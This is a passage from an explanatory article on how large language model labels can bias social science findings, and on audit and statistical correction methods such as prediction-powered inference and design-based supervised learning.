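More accurate labels do not always reduce the error in a study's findings, as the YouTube study found for some labels. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) simulates a study that uses the notes of 10,000 patients to test whether a new drug has more side effects than an older one. The correct estimate is 1.0. A coder who mislabels 15% of the notes at random gives an estimate of 0.62. A coder with 93.6% accuracy, whose misses fall mostly on patients who took the new drug, gives 0.37, which makes the drug look much safer than it is. Another coder, with 93.8% accuracy and misses mostly on patients who took the older drug, gives 1.43.

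### Four kinds of wrong conclusion

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often model labels lead researchers to the wrong conclusion. They distinguish four kinds of error, and the model in the two-party example can produce all of them. Suppose that each party now posts 2,000 messages and 30% of Party A's are still hostile. If $h$ is the true share of hostile messages from Party B, the model reports

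$$0.90\,h + 0.15\,(1-h)$$

The differences below are Party B's rate minus Party A's, in percentage points.

| True rate for Party B | True difference | Reported difference | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | +7.0 | Type I: a significant difference where there is none |
| 20% | −10 | −0.5 | Type II: no significant difference where there is one |
| 26% | −4 | +4.0 | Type S: a significant difference in the wrong direction |
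| 40% | +10 | +14.5 | Type M: the right direction but the wrong size |

Baumann and colleagues counted these errors across 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets, covering material such as hate speech, party manifestos and news articles. They had 18 models, ranging from very small ones such as Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o, label the texts with at least five prompts per task. This produced 13 million labels.

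They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about whether a label is more common in one group of texts than in another, such as whether Conservative manifestos take right-wing economic positions more often than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they ran a regression with the reference labels, most of which came from people, and repeated it with each set of model labels. They counted a model's conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one based on the reference labels. The overall rate in this table gives equal weight to hypotheses where the reference labels showed a difference between the groups and hypotheses where they didn't.

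| Labels from | Wrong conclusions overall | False difference (Type I) | Missed difference (Type II) | Wrong direction (Type S) | Average error in size (Type M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31% | 26% | 32% | 4% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32% | 26% | 32% | 5% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 29% | 37% | 7% | 48% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50% | 26% | 59% | 16% | 77% |
| Random guessing | 53% | 8% | 93% | 4% | |

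Labels from the strongest models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, and labels from the smallest models did so about half the time. For all 18 models, the labels hid real differences more often than they produced false ones. But GPT-4o's labels produced false differences about three times as often as random guessing did, which suggests that many of its errors depended on features that differed between the groups.

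The risk of drawing a wrong conclusion from the labels ranged from 5% for detecting humour to more than 65% for some models on political ideology. Even accurate labels could lead to wrong conclusions. In one task on essays, some labels with an F1 score of 0.93 did so for half of the hypotheses.

Baumann and colleagues also estimated what predicts a wrong conclusion. Differences between tasks accounted for 21% of the variation they could explain, and F1 scores for 8%. Prompt style (brief or detailed, with or without worked examples) accounted for only about 0.1%. No style was reliably safer, but the wording of a particular prompt can still matter a great deal. A model's best and worst prompts for a task differed by more than 10 points of F1 on average, and any effect of that difference on the conclusions is counted under F1 scores in the analysis, not under prompt style.

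### Choosing the labels that give the desired result

Different models and prompts lead to different conclusions, so a researcher can try several and report only the one that supports a favoured claim. Baumann and colleagues found that for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no significant difference in the reference labels, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. Where the reference labels did show a difference, at least one combination hid it in 98.1% of cases and reversed it in 68.3%. With only the seven best models, a false difference was still possible in 69.7% of cases.

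The first of these figures depends heavily on the number of attempts. Eighteen models with five prompts each give 90 sets of labels. If each set had an independent 5% chance of producing a false difference, at least one would do so 99% of the time ($1 - 0.95^{90}$), even if the labels were meaningless. The greater danger is that each attempt is cheap and easy to defend. Baumann and colleagues paid about $520 in fees to run GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on more than 145,000 texts with several prompts. Hiring one team of human coders after another until one produced the result a researcher wanted would be possible in principle, but too expensive to be practical.

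A researcher can also choose a prompt for its results without meaning to. Someone who gets an implausible result may blame the prompt and rewrite it until it produces the expected one. Each revision seems like an improvement, even though the researcher stops revising because of the result.

### When the human labels may be wrong

Baumann and colleagues count every result that differs from the human one as an error, but acknowledge that the human labels may themselves be wrong or biased. To reduce this problem, they removed texts on which the human coders had disagreed. In the blog post *Language Model Hacking*, Dallas Card argues that a strong model may be more reliable than the crowd workers or students who labelled some of these datasets. Because the most common error was missing a difference that the human labels showed, Card also suspects that some of the original findings came from selective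 analysis, in which case a model that failed to reproduce them would be right.

Card also questions the hypotheses. Only 48% of them compare groups recorded in the original data, such as parties or genders. The rest split the texts by length, by whether they contain a certain word, or at random. Few researchers would have reason to make most of these comparisons. Card adds that almost any two groups of texts differ slightly, so some of the "false" differences may be real ones that tests on the human labels narrowly missed.

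Card would have liked separate results for the random splits, since any difference between random halves must be false. But random splits cannot reveal the kind of bias in the two-party example. A model that rates Party B's messages more harshly would do so equally in both halves, so its labels would produce a false difference only at the usual rate of 5%. Including these splits probably made the models look less biased than they were.

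Some of the counted errors may be due to chance. Baumann and colleagues compared the estimates from model and human labels directly and found that they differed significantly in only 58% to 66% of the cases where the conclusions disagreed. In the other cases, the two estimates may simply have fallen on opposite sides of the significance threshold.

A second human team would have provided a better comparison, because its labels would also have changed some conclusions. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) shows how much people can disagree. The three researchers and 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, separately labelled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. This table gives the average Krippendorff's alpha, excluding Mistral 7B, the oldest and weakest model.

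| Tasks | Between people | Between people and each model |
|---|---|---|
| Seven with higher human agreement | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| Seven with lower human agreement | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

The models also tended to disagree with people about the texts on which people disagreed with each other. In the more reliable tasks, a model matched one person's label 89% of the time when the other two people agreed, but 66% of the time when they did not. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote one study's codebook, agreement among the people rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several models came close to that level. Much of the original disagreement had therefore come from unclear rules.

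These people had no training for the tasks, so a trained team would probably have agreed more. Even so, we can't tell how much of the 31% in Baumann and colleagues' study comes from using a model and how much would come from swapping any coder for another. Nakamura and colleagues' results don't rule out bias, because a model's labels could still be skewed against one party on texts that people disagree about.

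Some of Baumann and colleagues' evidence does not depend on the human labels. When two models' labels for the same texts produce significant differences in opposite directions, at least one of the results must be wrong.

### Results with newer models

Yang and Wang repeated a study of economic news on Russian state television and found that the choice of model could reverse the result. In the original study, crowd workers judged whether each news item attributed events to Russian officials. Their labels linked officials to good news more often than to bad, by about 24 percentage points. Eight models relabelled the items. Labels from gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B reproduced the original result, while those from Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 2.5 72B linked officials more often to bad news. The labels from Gemma and gpt-oss-120B differed on half of the items.

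The other study that Yang and Wang repeated was a trial of a literacy programme in American schools. All eight models' essay scores showed that the programme improved pupils' writing, but the estimated effect ranged from 0.19 to 0.35, compared with 0.44 when people scored the essays.

*Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (Timoneda and Vallejo Vera, 2026) provides the closest real counterpart to the two-party example. It compares the incivility of Republican and Democratic legislators in about 2,900 tweets, using human labels and labels from ten combinations of model and prompt, with models including GPT-5.5 and Gemma 4. Republicans' tweets were less uncivil than Democrats' with the human labels but more uncivil with all ten sets of model labels, and eight of those ten differences were statistically significant.

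Timoneda and Vallejo Vera also trained a small RoBERTa model on the human labels and got a result close to the human one. This does not show that the coders were right, since RoBERTa would also have learned any leniency they showed towards Republicans. But a researcher who chose one of the ten model combinations would have published the opposite finding from a researcher who hired the coders.

GPT-5.5 did much better in a study of whether newspaper articles conveyed more political threats over time. When given worked examples, it produced nearly the same trend as the human labels, though Llama and Mistral overstated it. In a third study, of attack advertisements, the best models again came close to the human result. Models of the same generation can therefore come close to the human result in one study and reverse it in another. A statistical correction based on a random sample of human labels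 brought the estimates close to the human result in all three studies.

### The same error in many studies

If twenty teams study the same question and all use the same model to label text, they may repeat one bias and take their agreement as confirmation. Bias does less harm when the teams use human coders who make different mistakes, because some of their biases cancel out in the average.

Suppose that biased labels typically shift a study's result by $\sigma$ points, and that $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors of any two studies. The typical error in the average of $k$ studies is then

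$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}}$$

For twenty studies with a typical error of 7 points each, this gives:

| Correlation between studies' errors | Typical error in the average |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 points |
| 0.2 | 3.4 points |
| 0.8 | 6.3 points |
| 1 | 7.0 points |

Human teams can share errors too, especially if they use the same codebook or come from similar backgrounds. Any study that uses the Supreme Court Database's direction labels, for example, inherits the bias that Harvey and Woodruff found in them. But when researchers use the same model to label data on parties, courts and wars, its errors can affect all of their studies, even though each researcher believes their data are independent.

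Different models make many of the same errors. In the incivility study, pairs drawn from the five best combinations of model and prompt both mislabelled, on average, 52% of the tweets that either one mislabelled. If their errors had been unrelated, the figure would have been about 13%. In the study of threats, the overlap was 63%, compared with an expected 12%. An error here means a disagreement with the human label, so texts that people mislabelled or that have no clear answer would also raise the overlap.

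Questions with known answers avoid part of this problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right.

Forecasting offers a rough comparison of how much models and people share errors. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, while the usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. But labelling is a different task, and human coders who follow the same codebook may share more errors than forecasters do.

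Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models made more similar errors, as did models from the same developer. If this pattern holds, models would make fewer mistakes as they improve, but different models would share a larger proportion of them.

Models still differ enough that labeling with a second one can expose some errors. Yang and Wang found that leading models gave different answers to between 16% and 38% of the questions in a widely used test of knowledge and reasoning. Trying another model could have shown a researcher that the result in the Russian television study was fragile, but it would have given false reassurance in the incivility study, where all ten combinations of model and prompt disagreed with the human coders in the same direction.

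## How can the bias be found and corrected?

Running a second model exposes only the errors that the two models don't share, so a researcher also needs texts that people have coded by hand. The researcher can then use the same texts to correct the study's results. Many researchers skip this check. Baumann and colleagues reviewed 93 papers that tested models as coders or gave advice on using them. Of the 85 that recommended models, at least under some conditions, 48 disregarded validation.

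### Auditing the labels

An audit starts from the conclusion the researcher wants to draw, because that determines which errors could distort it. A comparison of two parties is distorted if error rates differ between the parties, and a study of change over time is distorted if they differ between early and late texts. The researcher should write down which differences in error rates matter before looking at any results. This protects only against biases that someone thought of, so a team worried about parties may never notice that the model misreads one dialect.

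Next, the researcher draws a random sample for hand coding, with enough texts from each group. In the earlier example, 30% of each party's posts were hostile, and the model wrongly flagged 5% of Party A's harmless posts and 15% of Party B's. Fifty posts per party would include about 35 harmless ones, and the 10-point gap would have a standard error of about 7 points, too large to distinguish the gap from chance. With 200 posts per party, the standard error falls to about 3.5 points. Estimating how many hostile posts the model misses takes a larger sample when such posts are rare. If only 5% were hostile, 200 posts would include only about ten of them. The researcher can then sample more heavily from posts that are likely to be hostile, as long as every post has some chance of selection and the researcher records that chance.

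The coders label the sample without seeing the model's labels, and the researcher compares the model's errors between groups. Oded (2026) did this in *Whose Side Are You On?* for 2.7 million Reddit comments on the war between Israel and Hamas. GPT-4o mini labelled about 38,000 comments, and a small classifier trained mainly on those labels then labelled the whole collection. On 1,057 hand-coded comments, the classifier had a fairly good F1 of 0.79, weighted by category size. But it mislabelled 12.9% of the pro-Israel comments as pro-Palestinian, and only 6.5% of the pro-Palestinian comments as pro-Israel. One person coded all 1,057 comments, so part of the gap could come from how that person read them. A comparison with human labels also misses any bias that the coders share with the model.

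A researcher can swap the names, parties or languages in a text and count how often the model's label flips. This needs no hand coding, so it is practical for thousands of texts. Rerunning the unchanged texts gives the baseline flip rate. The test detects only the cues that the researcher changes. If a model recognises a party by its vocabulary, it may be equally biased against both versions of a text, and the flip rate will be zero. Translation can also change a text's tone, so a flip may not be due to the language itself.

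The researcher should then repeat the whole analysis with other models and prompts, not just compare their accuracy. Even if the result holds, it may still come from errors that the models share. In Baumann and colleagues' tests, choosing the model that scored best on the hand-coded sample lowered the risk of a wrong conclusion by only about 4 percentage points compared with always using GPT-4o. For some of the labels that Stolwijk and colleagues studied, choosing a model this way would have increased the bias.

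Finally, the researcher reports every combination of model, version, prompt and settings tried, with the result from each. Baumann and colleagues recommend registering these choices in advance, which makes it harder to search for a convenient result. They also advise more caution when a p-value is close to 0.05, because wrong conclusions were most common near that threshold. Full reporting cannot reveal a bias that affects every combination tried.

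### Correcting the estimate

If the audit finds a bias, the researcher does not have to discard the model's labels. The hand-coded sample shows how far the labels are from the human ones on average, and the researcher can add that difference to the model's result for all texts:

$$\text{corrected share} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} m_j}_{\text{average model label, all texts}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (h_i - m_i)}_{\text{average human minus model, sample}}$$

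Here $m$ is the model's label and $h$ is the human label, with 1 for hostile and 0 for not hostile. Suppose coders label 200 posts from each party, all correctly, and the sample contains the model's errors in the same proportions as the full collection.

| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| Model's figure for all posts | 30.5% | 37.5% |
| Hostile posts missed in the sample | 6 of 60 | 6 of 60 |
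| Harmless posts wrongly flagged in the sample | 7 of 140 | 21 of 140 |
| Average human minus model | −0.5 points | −7.5 points |
| Corrected figure | 30% | 30% |
| Standard error, corrected | 1.8 points | 2.5 points |
| Standard error, hand labels alone | 3.2 points | 3.2 points |

The standard errors are for a very large collection, where nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 200 differences. Most of those differences are zero, so they vary less than the hand labels. With hand labels alone, the researcher would need about 325 posts from Party B and 650 from Party A to get the same precision.

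Stolwijk and colleagues say that corrections of this kind work only for small to medium-sized samples. The formula can be used on a large collection, but adding more model-labelled posts eventually stops making the estimate more precise. Labelling another million posts with the model would leave the standard error for Party B at about 2.5 points, and only more hand coding would reduce it.

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) developed this approach for averages, regression coefficients and other quantities. Its confidence intervals are valid no matter how the model works or how accurate it is. But a poor model can make the result less precise than hand labels alone (*PPI++*, 2023). If the model had wrongly flagged 40% of Party B's harmless posts, the corrected figure would have a standard error of 3.5 points, compared with 3.2 from the hand labels alone.

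*PPI++* solves this by multiplying the model's labels by a weight $\lambda$ in both parts of the formula. With $\lambda = 0$, the estimate uses only the hand labels, and with $\lambda = 1$ it is the formula above. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the model is biased. The best weight for the poor model is about 0.42, which lowers the standard error to 2.9 points. For the original model, the best weight is 0.67, which lowers the standard error from 2.5 to 2.3 points.

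### Design-based supervised learning

Egami and his co-authors built a similar correction for social scientists who use labels as the outcome in a regression. In design-based supervised learning, which Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, introduced, the researcher first uses the hand-coded texts to train a second, statistical model. It predicts the human label from the language model's label and other features, such as the author's party. Each text then gets an adjusted value:

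$$\tilde{y}_i = \hat{g}_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\,(h_i - \hat{g}_i)$$

In this formula, $\hat{g}_i$ is the predicted human label, $R_i$ is 1 if a person coded the text and 0 if not, and $\pi_i$ is the text's chance of being selected for hand coding. A text that nobody coded keeps its prediction. For a coded text, the formula multiplies the prediction error by $1/\pi_i$ so that it also accounts for similar texts that nobody coded.

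Suppose each post has a 2% chance of being selected for hand-coding. One selected post has a prediction of 0.9, but the coder finds it harmless, so its adjusted value is 0.9 − 50 × 0.9 = −44.1. This value makes no sense as a label for one post, but over many posts the adjusted values average out to the human labels, and the researcher uses them as the outcome in the regression. The researcher also splits the texts into groups and predicts the labels in each group from the hand-coded texts in the others, so that a text's own human label doesn't affect its prediction.

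Both methods depend on how the researcher chose the hand-coded texts. Prediction-powered inference in its simplest form needs a simple random sample. Design-based supervised learning allows texts to have different chances of selection, but the researcher must know each one, and none can be zero. Suppose a researcher hand-codes only posts that the model has flagged. For Party B, 28% of them (105 of 375) would be false alarms. Subtracting 28 points from 37.5% would give 9.5%, less than a third of the true figure. Weighting could not correct this, because unflagged posts had no chance of selection, so the sample would contain none of the model's misses. A sample also can't represent texts that arrive after the researcher has drawn it.

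Egami and colleagues tested their method on 18 datasets. On 17 of them, they estimated how common each category was, using 100 hand labels and labels from Flan-UL2, an older open model. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) for four of these datasets, in percentage points.

| Task | Model's accuracy | Model labels alone | 100 hand labels alone | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
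| Misinformation | 78% | 9.2 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Emotion | 70% | 2.9 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Toxicity | 57% | 34.9 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Hate speech | 36% | 10.1 | 3.7 | 3.6 |

For emotion, the uncorrected labels gave estimates slightly closer to the true shares than the corrected ones did. But their 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 67% of the time, compared with 94% after correction, so a researcher would have been too sure of the result. For toxicity, the model was so inaccurate that its labels added almost nothing to the hand labels, but including them did no harm. Current models are far stronger than Flan-UL2 and should save more hand coding wherever their labels are closer to the human ones.

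### More missed differences

The corrections have a drawback, which Baumann and colleagues measured by testing 21 ways of using 25 to 1,000 hand labels. The methods included design-based supervised learning and confidence-driven inference, a related approach in which people hand-code more of the texts that the model has probably mislabelled.

Replacing some of the model's labels with hand labels, without any further correction, still produced false differences for 30% to 38% of the hypotheses where no real difference existed. With 100 hand labels, confidence-driven inference reduced this rate to about the intended 5%, and design-based supervised learning also reduced it considerably. But the corrected analyses missed real differences more often, by up to 60 percentage points, than the uncorrected analysis of mixed model and hand labels.

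The two-party example suggests why. After correction, the difference between the parties has a standard error of about 3.1 points. If the true difference were 5 points, the study would find it significant only about a third of the time. Without the correction, almost any difference is significant in a very large collection, including the false one of 7 points. Much of the apparent ability to detect real differences was therefore unjustified confidence. Baumann and colleagues call this an inherent statistical trade-off, not a failure of the methods.

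Surprisingly, 1,000 hand labels alone did better on average than any method that also used a model, though they still led to a wrong conclusion about 20% of the time. In theory, combining the two with a well-chosen weight should be at least as precise as using hand labels alone, but this is guaranteed only for large samples. Estimating the weight or the prediction model from a few hundred texts may add errors. But when a project had only a handful of hand labels, adding labels from a strong model lowered the overall risk.

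These corrections apply when the label is the outcome. If the labels define the groups, as when Oded compared the toxicity of pro-Israel and pro-Palestinian comments, the researcher needs a different method. Oded used the classifier's error rates to work out how much mislabelling had mixed the two groups. The correction raised the gap in toxicity from 0.041 to 0.053 on a scale from 0 to 1, with pro-Palestinian comments rated more toxic. It raised the gap in average net votes from 5.3 to 6.8.

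Both gaps grew by 29%, because this method multiplies every gap by the same factor and can never make one smaller. The method assumes that the classifier's errors are unrelated to toxicity. If the classifier tends to label abusive comments as pro-Palestinian, those errors will create a toxicity gap, and the correction will widen it. Oded acknowledges the assumption and treats the uncorrected and corrected gaps as lower and upper limits, but if the errors are related to toxicity in this way, the true gap could lie below both.

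### Can a model replace a coder?

A corrected average does not provide labels for individual texts. Researchers who need those labels must decide whether the model is good enough to replace a human coder. An accuracy score does not settle this, because human coders also disagree with the majority label. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, instead compare the model with each human coder.

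At least three people label the same random sample, usually of 50 to 100 texts. The researcher sets one coder aside and checks, for each text, whether the model or that coder agrees more closely with the remaining people. Suppose they tie on 72 of 100 texts, the model does better on 12, and the coder does better on 16. The coder is then ahead by 4 percentage points, with a standard error of about 5.

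Because a model is cheaper, the test allows it to be somewhat worse than a human coder. The suggested allowance is 10 points against crowd workers, 15 against trained assistants and 20 against experts. In the example, the model would win against an expert, since the expert's true lead is very unlikely to be as large as 20 points. It would not win against a crowd worker, because the sample is too small to rule out a 10-point lead for the worker. The researcher repeats the comparison for every coder and adjusts for the number of tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the coders. A model that passes is therefore not much worse than a person, but it is not necessarily better.

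Calderon and colleagues tested six models from the GPT-4o generation on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some version of the prompt, but a model could pass on a whole dataset and still fail on parts of it. When judging the emotional support that chatbots gave to queer teenagers, every model passed on sensitivity but failed on four of the other nine aspects.

The test requires the same people to label every text, which many projects cannot arrange. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each text, replaces one with the model's label and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. By default, disagreement may rise by no more than 10%. For example, if alpha among people is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40 and may rise to 0.44, so alpha with the model included must stay above 0.56 with reasonable certainty.

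The test covered 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra, and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Even with the best prompt for each, models passed in only 47% of the 201 combinations of model and dataset. No model passed on the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. One collection of images had known correct labels, so it could be used to check the test itself. There, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and all 36 less accurate combinations failed.

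Neither test measures bias between groups of texts. The model in the two-party example, which is 93.5% accurate for Party A and 86.5% for Party B, might still pass on the combined sample. A researcher could check for this by running the test separately on each party's posts. A model can also pass despite bias between groups of coders. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a model that followed the larger of two groups usually passed, even though its labels didn't reflect the smaller group's view. They suggest testing the model against each group separately, which requires at least three labels from that group for every text.

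Both tests also reward agreement with the other coders, even when those coders are wrong. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for categorical labels, a model that always gives the majority label gets the highest possible score. Baumann and colleagues found that passing the test did not guarantee reliable conclusions in later analysis.

### How well other remedies work

Hiding party names takes little effort and is more dependable than telling a model to ignore them, which failed in the Austrian experiment. A name that is not in the text cannot change the label. However, the gain may be small if the rest of the text reveals the party. A researcher can measure the effect by labelling the hand-coded sample with and without names and comparing the gaps in error rates between groups.

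Training a model on human labels has better evidence behind it. In the Rohingya interviews, it spread errors more evenly across groups of speakers, and in news articles it reduced the exaggerated link between sentiment and ideology. Ashwin and colleagues argue that because a project needs expert labels to check for bias anyway, it should probably use them to train a small classifier of its own. They also asked language models to write variations of the training texts, but this improved results only marginally and in a few cases.

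A small set of human labels may not be enough to train an accurate classifier. When Oded trained one on about 850 hand-coded comments, its F1 was 0.72, compared with 0.80 for the same type of classifier trained on the much larger set of GPT-4o mini labels. The 0.72 is imprecise because it comes from only 106 test comments. A classifier trained on human labels also learns the coders' biases. Training it uses up labels that the project needs for testing or correction, unless the researcher splits them as Egami and colleagues do.

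Combining several models or prompts helps less. In the tests by Omar and colleagues, a majority vote over three prompts passed in 41% of cases, compared with 37% for a plain prompt. Calderon and colleagues found that combining models and prompts did no better than giving a single model four worked examples. Voting also does not correct errors that the models share.

Human review may fail to correct a model's bias, because reviewers may drift towards the label they are shown. In the study of annotation assistants, experts chose the models' labels more often when they could see the models' suggestions. Some of this increase may be improvement, because a suggestion can point to something the expert overlooked, but we can't tell from the agreement rate alone how much is improvement and how much is deference.

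Reviewers' deference to the model's labels does the most harm in the sample used for correction. If reviewers in the two-party example accepted 30% of the model's mistakes, the corrected figure for Party B would be about 32% instead of 30%, and about 2 points of the 7-point false difference between the parties would remain. The coders of that sample should therefore finish before they see any model labels. If a project wants people to review the model's labels for the remaining texts, it can test for deference by showing reviewers the model's suggestions for a random half of a test set and checking whether they make more of the model's mistakes in that half.

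### When the human coders are biased

All these corrections move the results towards what the human coders would have said. Suppose the coders in the two-party example miss 20% of Party A's hostile posts but label Party B's correctly. The corrected figures will be 24% for Party A and 30% for Party B. The correction has replaced the model's false 7-point difference with a false 6-point difference caused by the coders, and the confidence interval does not reflect the coders' error.

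Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, simulated studies in which coders tended to make mistakes on the same difficult texts. They corrected automated labels with the majority label of two coders. The estimated share of texts in the category was almost exactly right because the coders' misses and false alarms nearly cancelled. But the estimated effect of a text's characteristics on its label was much too small, and none of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value. Taking a majority did not help because the coders shared many errors.

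A similar problem appeared in an analysis of about 116,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. The analysis estimated how much less likely logged-in editors were to make personal attacks, and the target estimate was −1.42. Using automated labels alone gave an error of 0.39, and correcting them with ordinary crowd labels only reduced the error to 0.33.

Chew and Williams propose a second layer of correction. An expert decides the correct label for a random part of the hand-coded sample. The researcher uses those decisions to correct the coders' labels, then uses the coders' labels to correct the model's. The expert can review more of the texts on which coders disagree, but must also review some on which they agree, because mistakes that all the coders share can only be found there. In the Wikipedia test, this reduced the error to 0.01. In the tests where the coders' labels contained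 useful information, the typical error was 10% to 17% smaller than when using only the expert decisions.

If the expert is biased, the final estimate will be biased too, as Chew and Williams confirm in a further simulation. In the Wikipedia test, the "expert" decisions and the target both came from a panel of crowd workers, so the test could not show whether that panel judged personal attacks fairly.

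Official records can replace the expert for some labels, but not for hostility. For hostility, a study can recruit two groups of coders with different political views, have both label the same sample, and calculate the correction separately with each group's labels. If Party B comes out more hostile both times, the finding does not depend on which group did the coding. If the results conflict, the study should report both, because more hand coding by either group would make that group's estimate more precise without resolving the disagreement.
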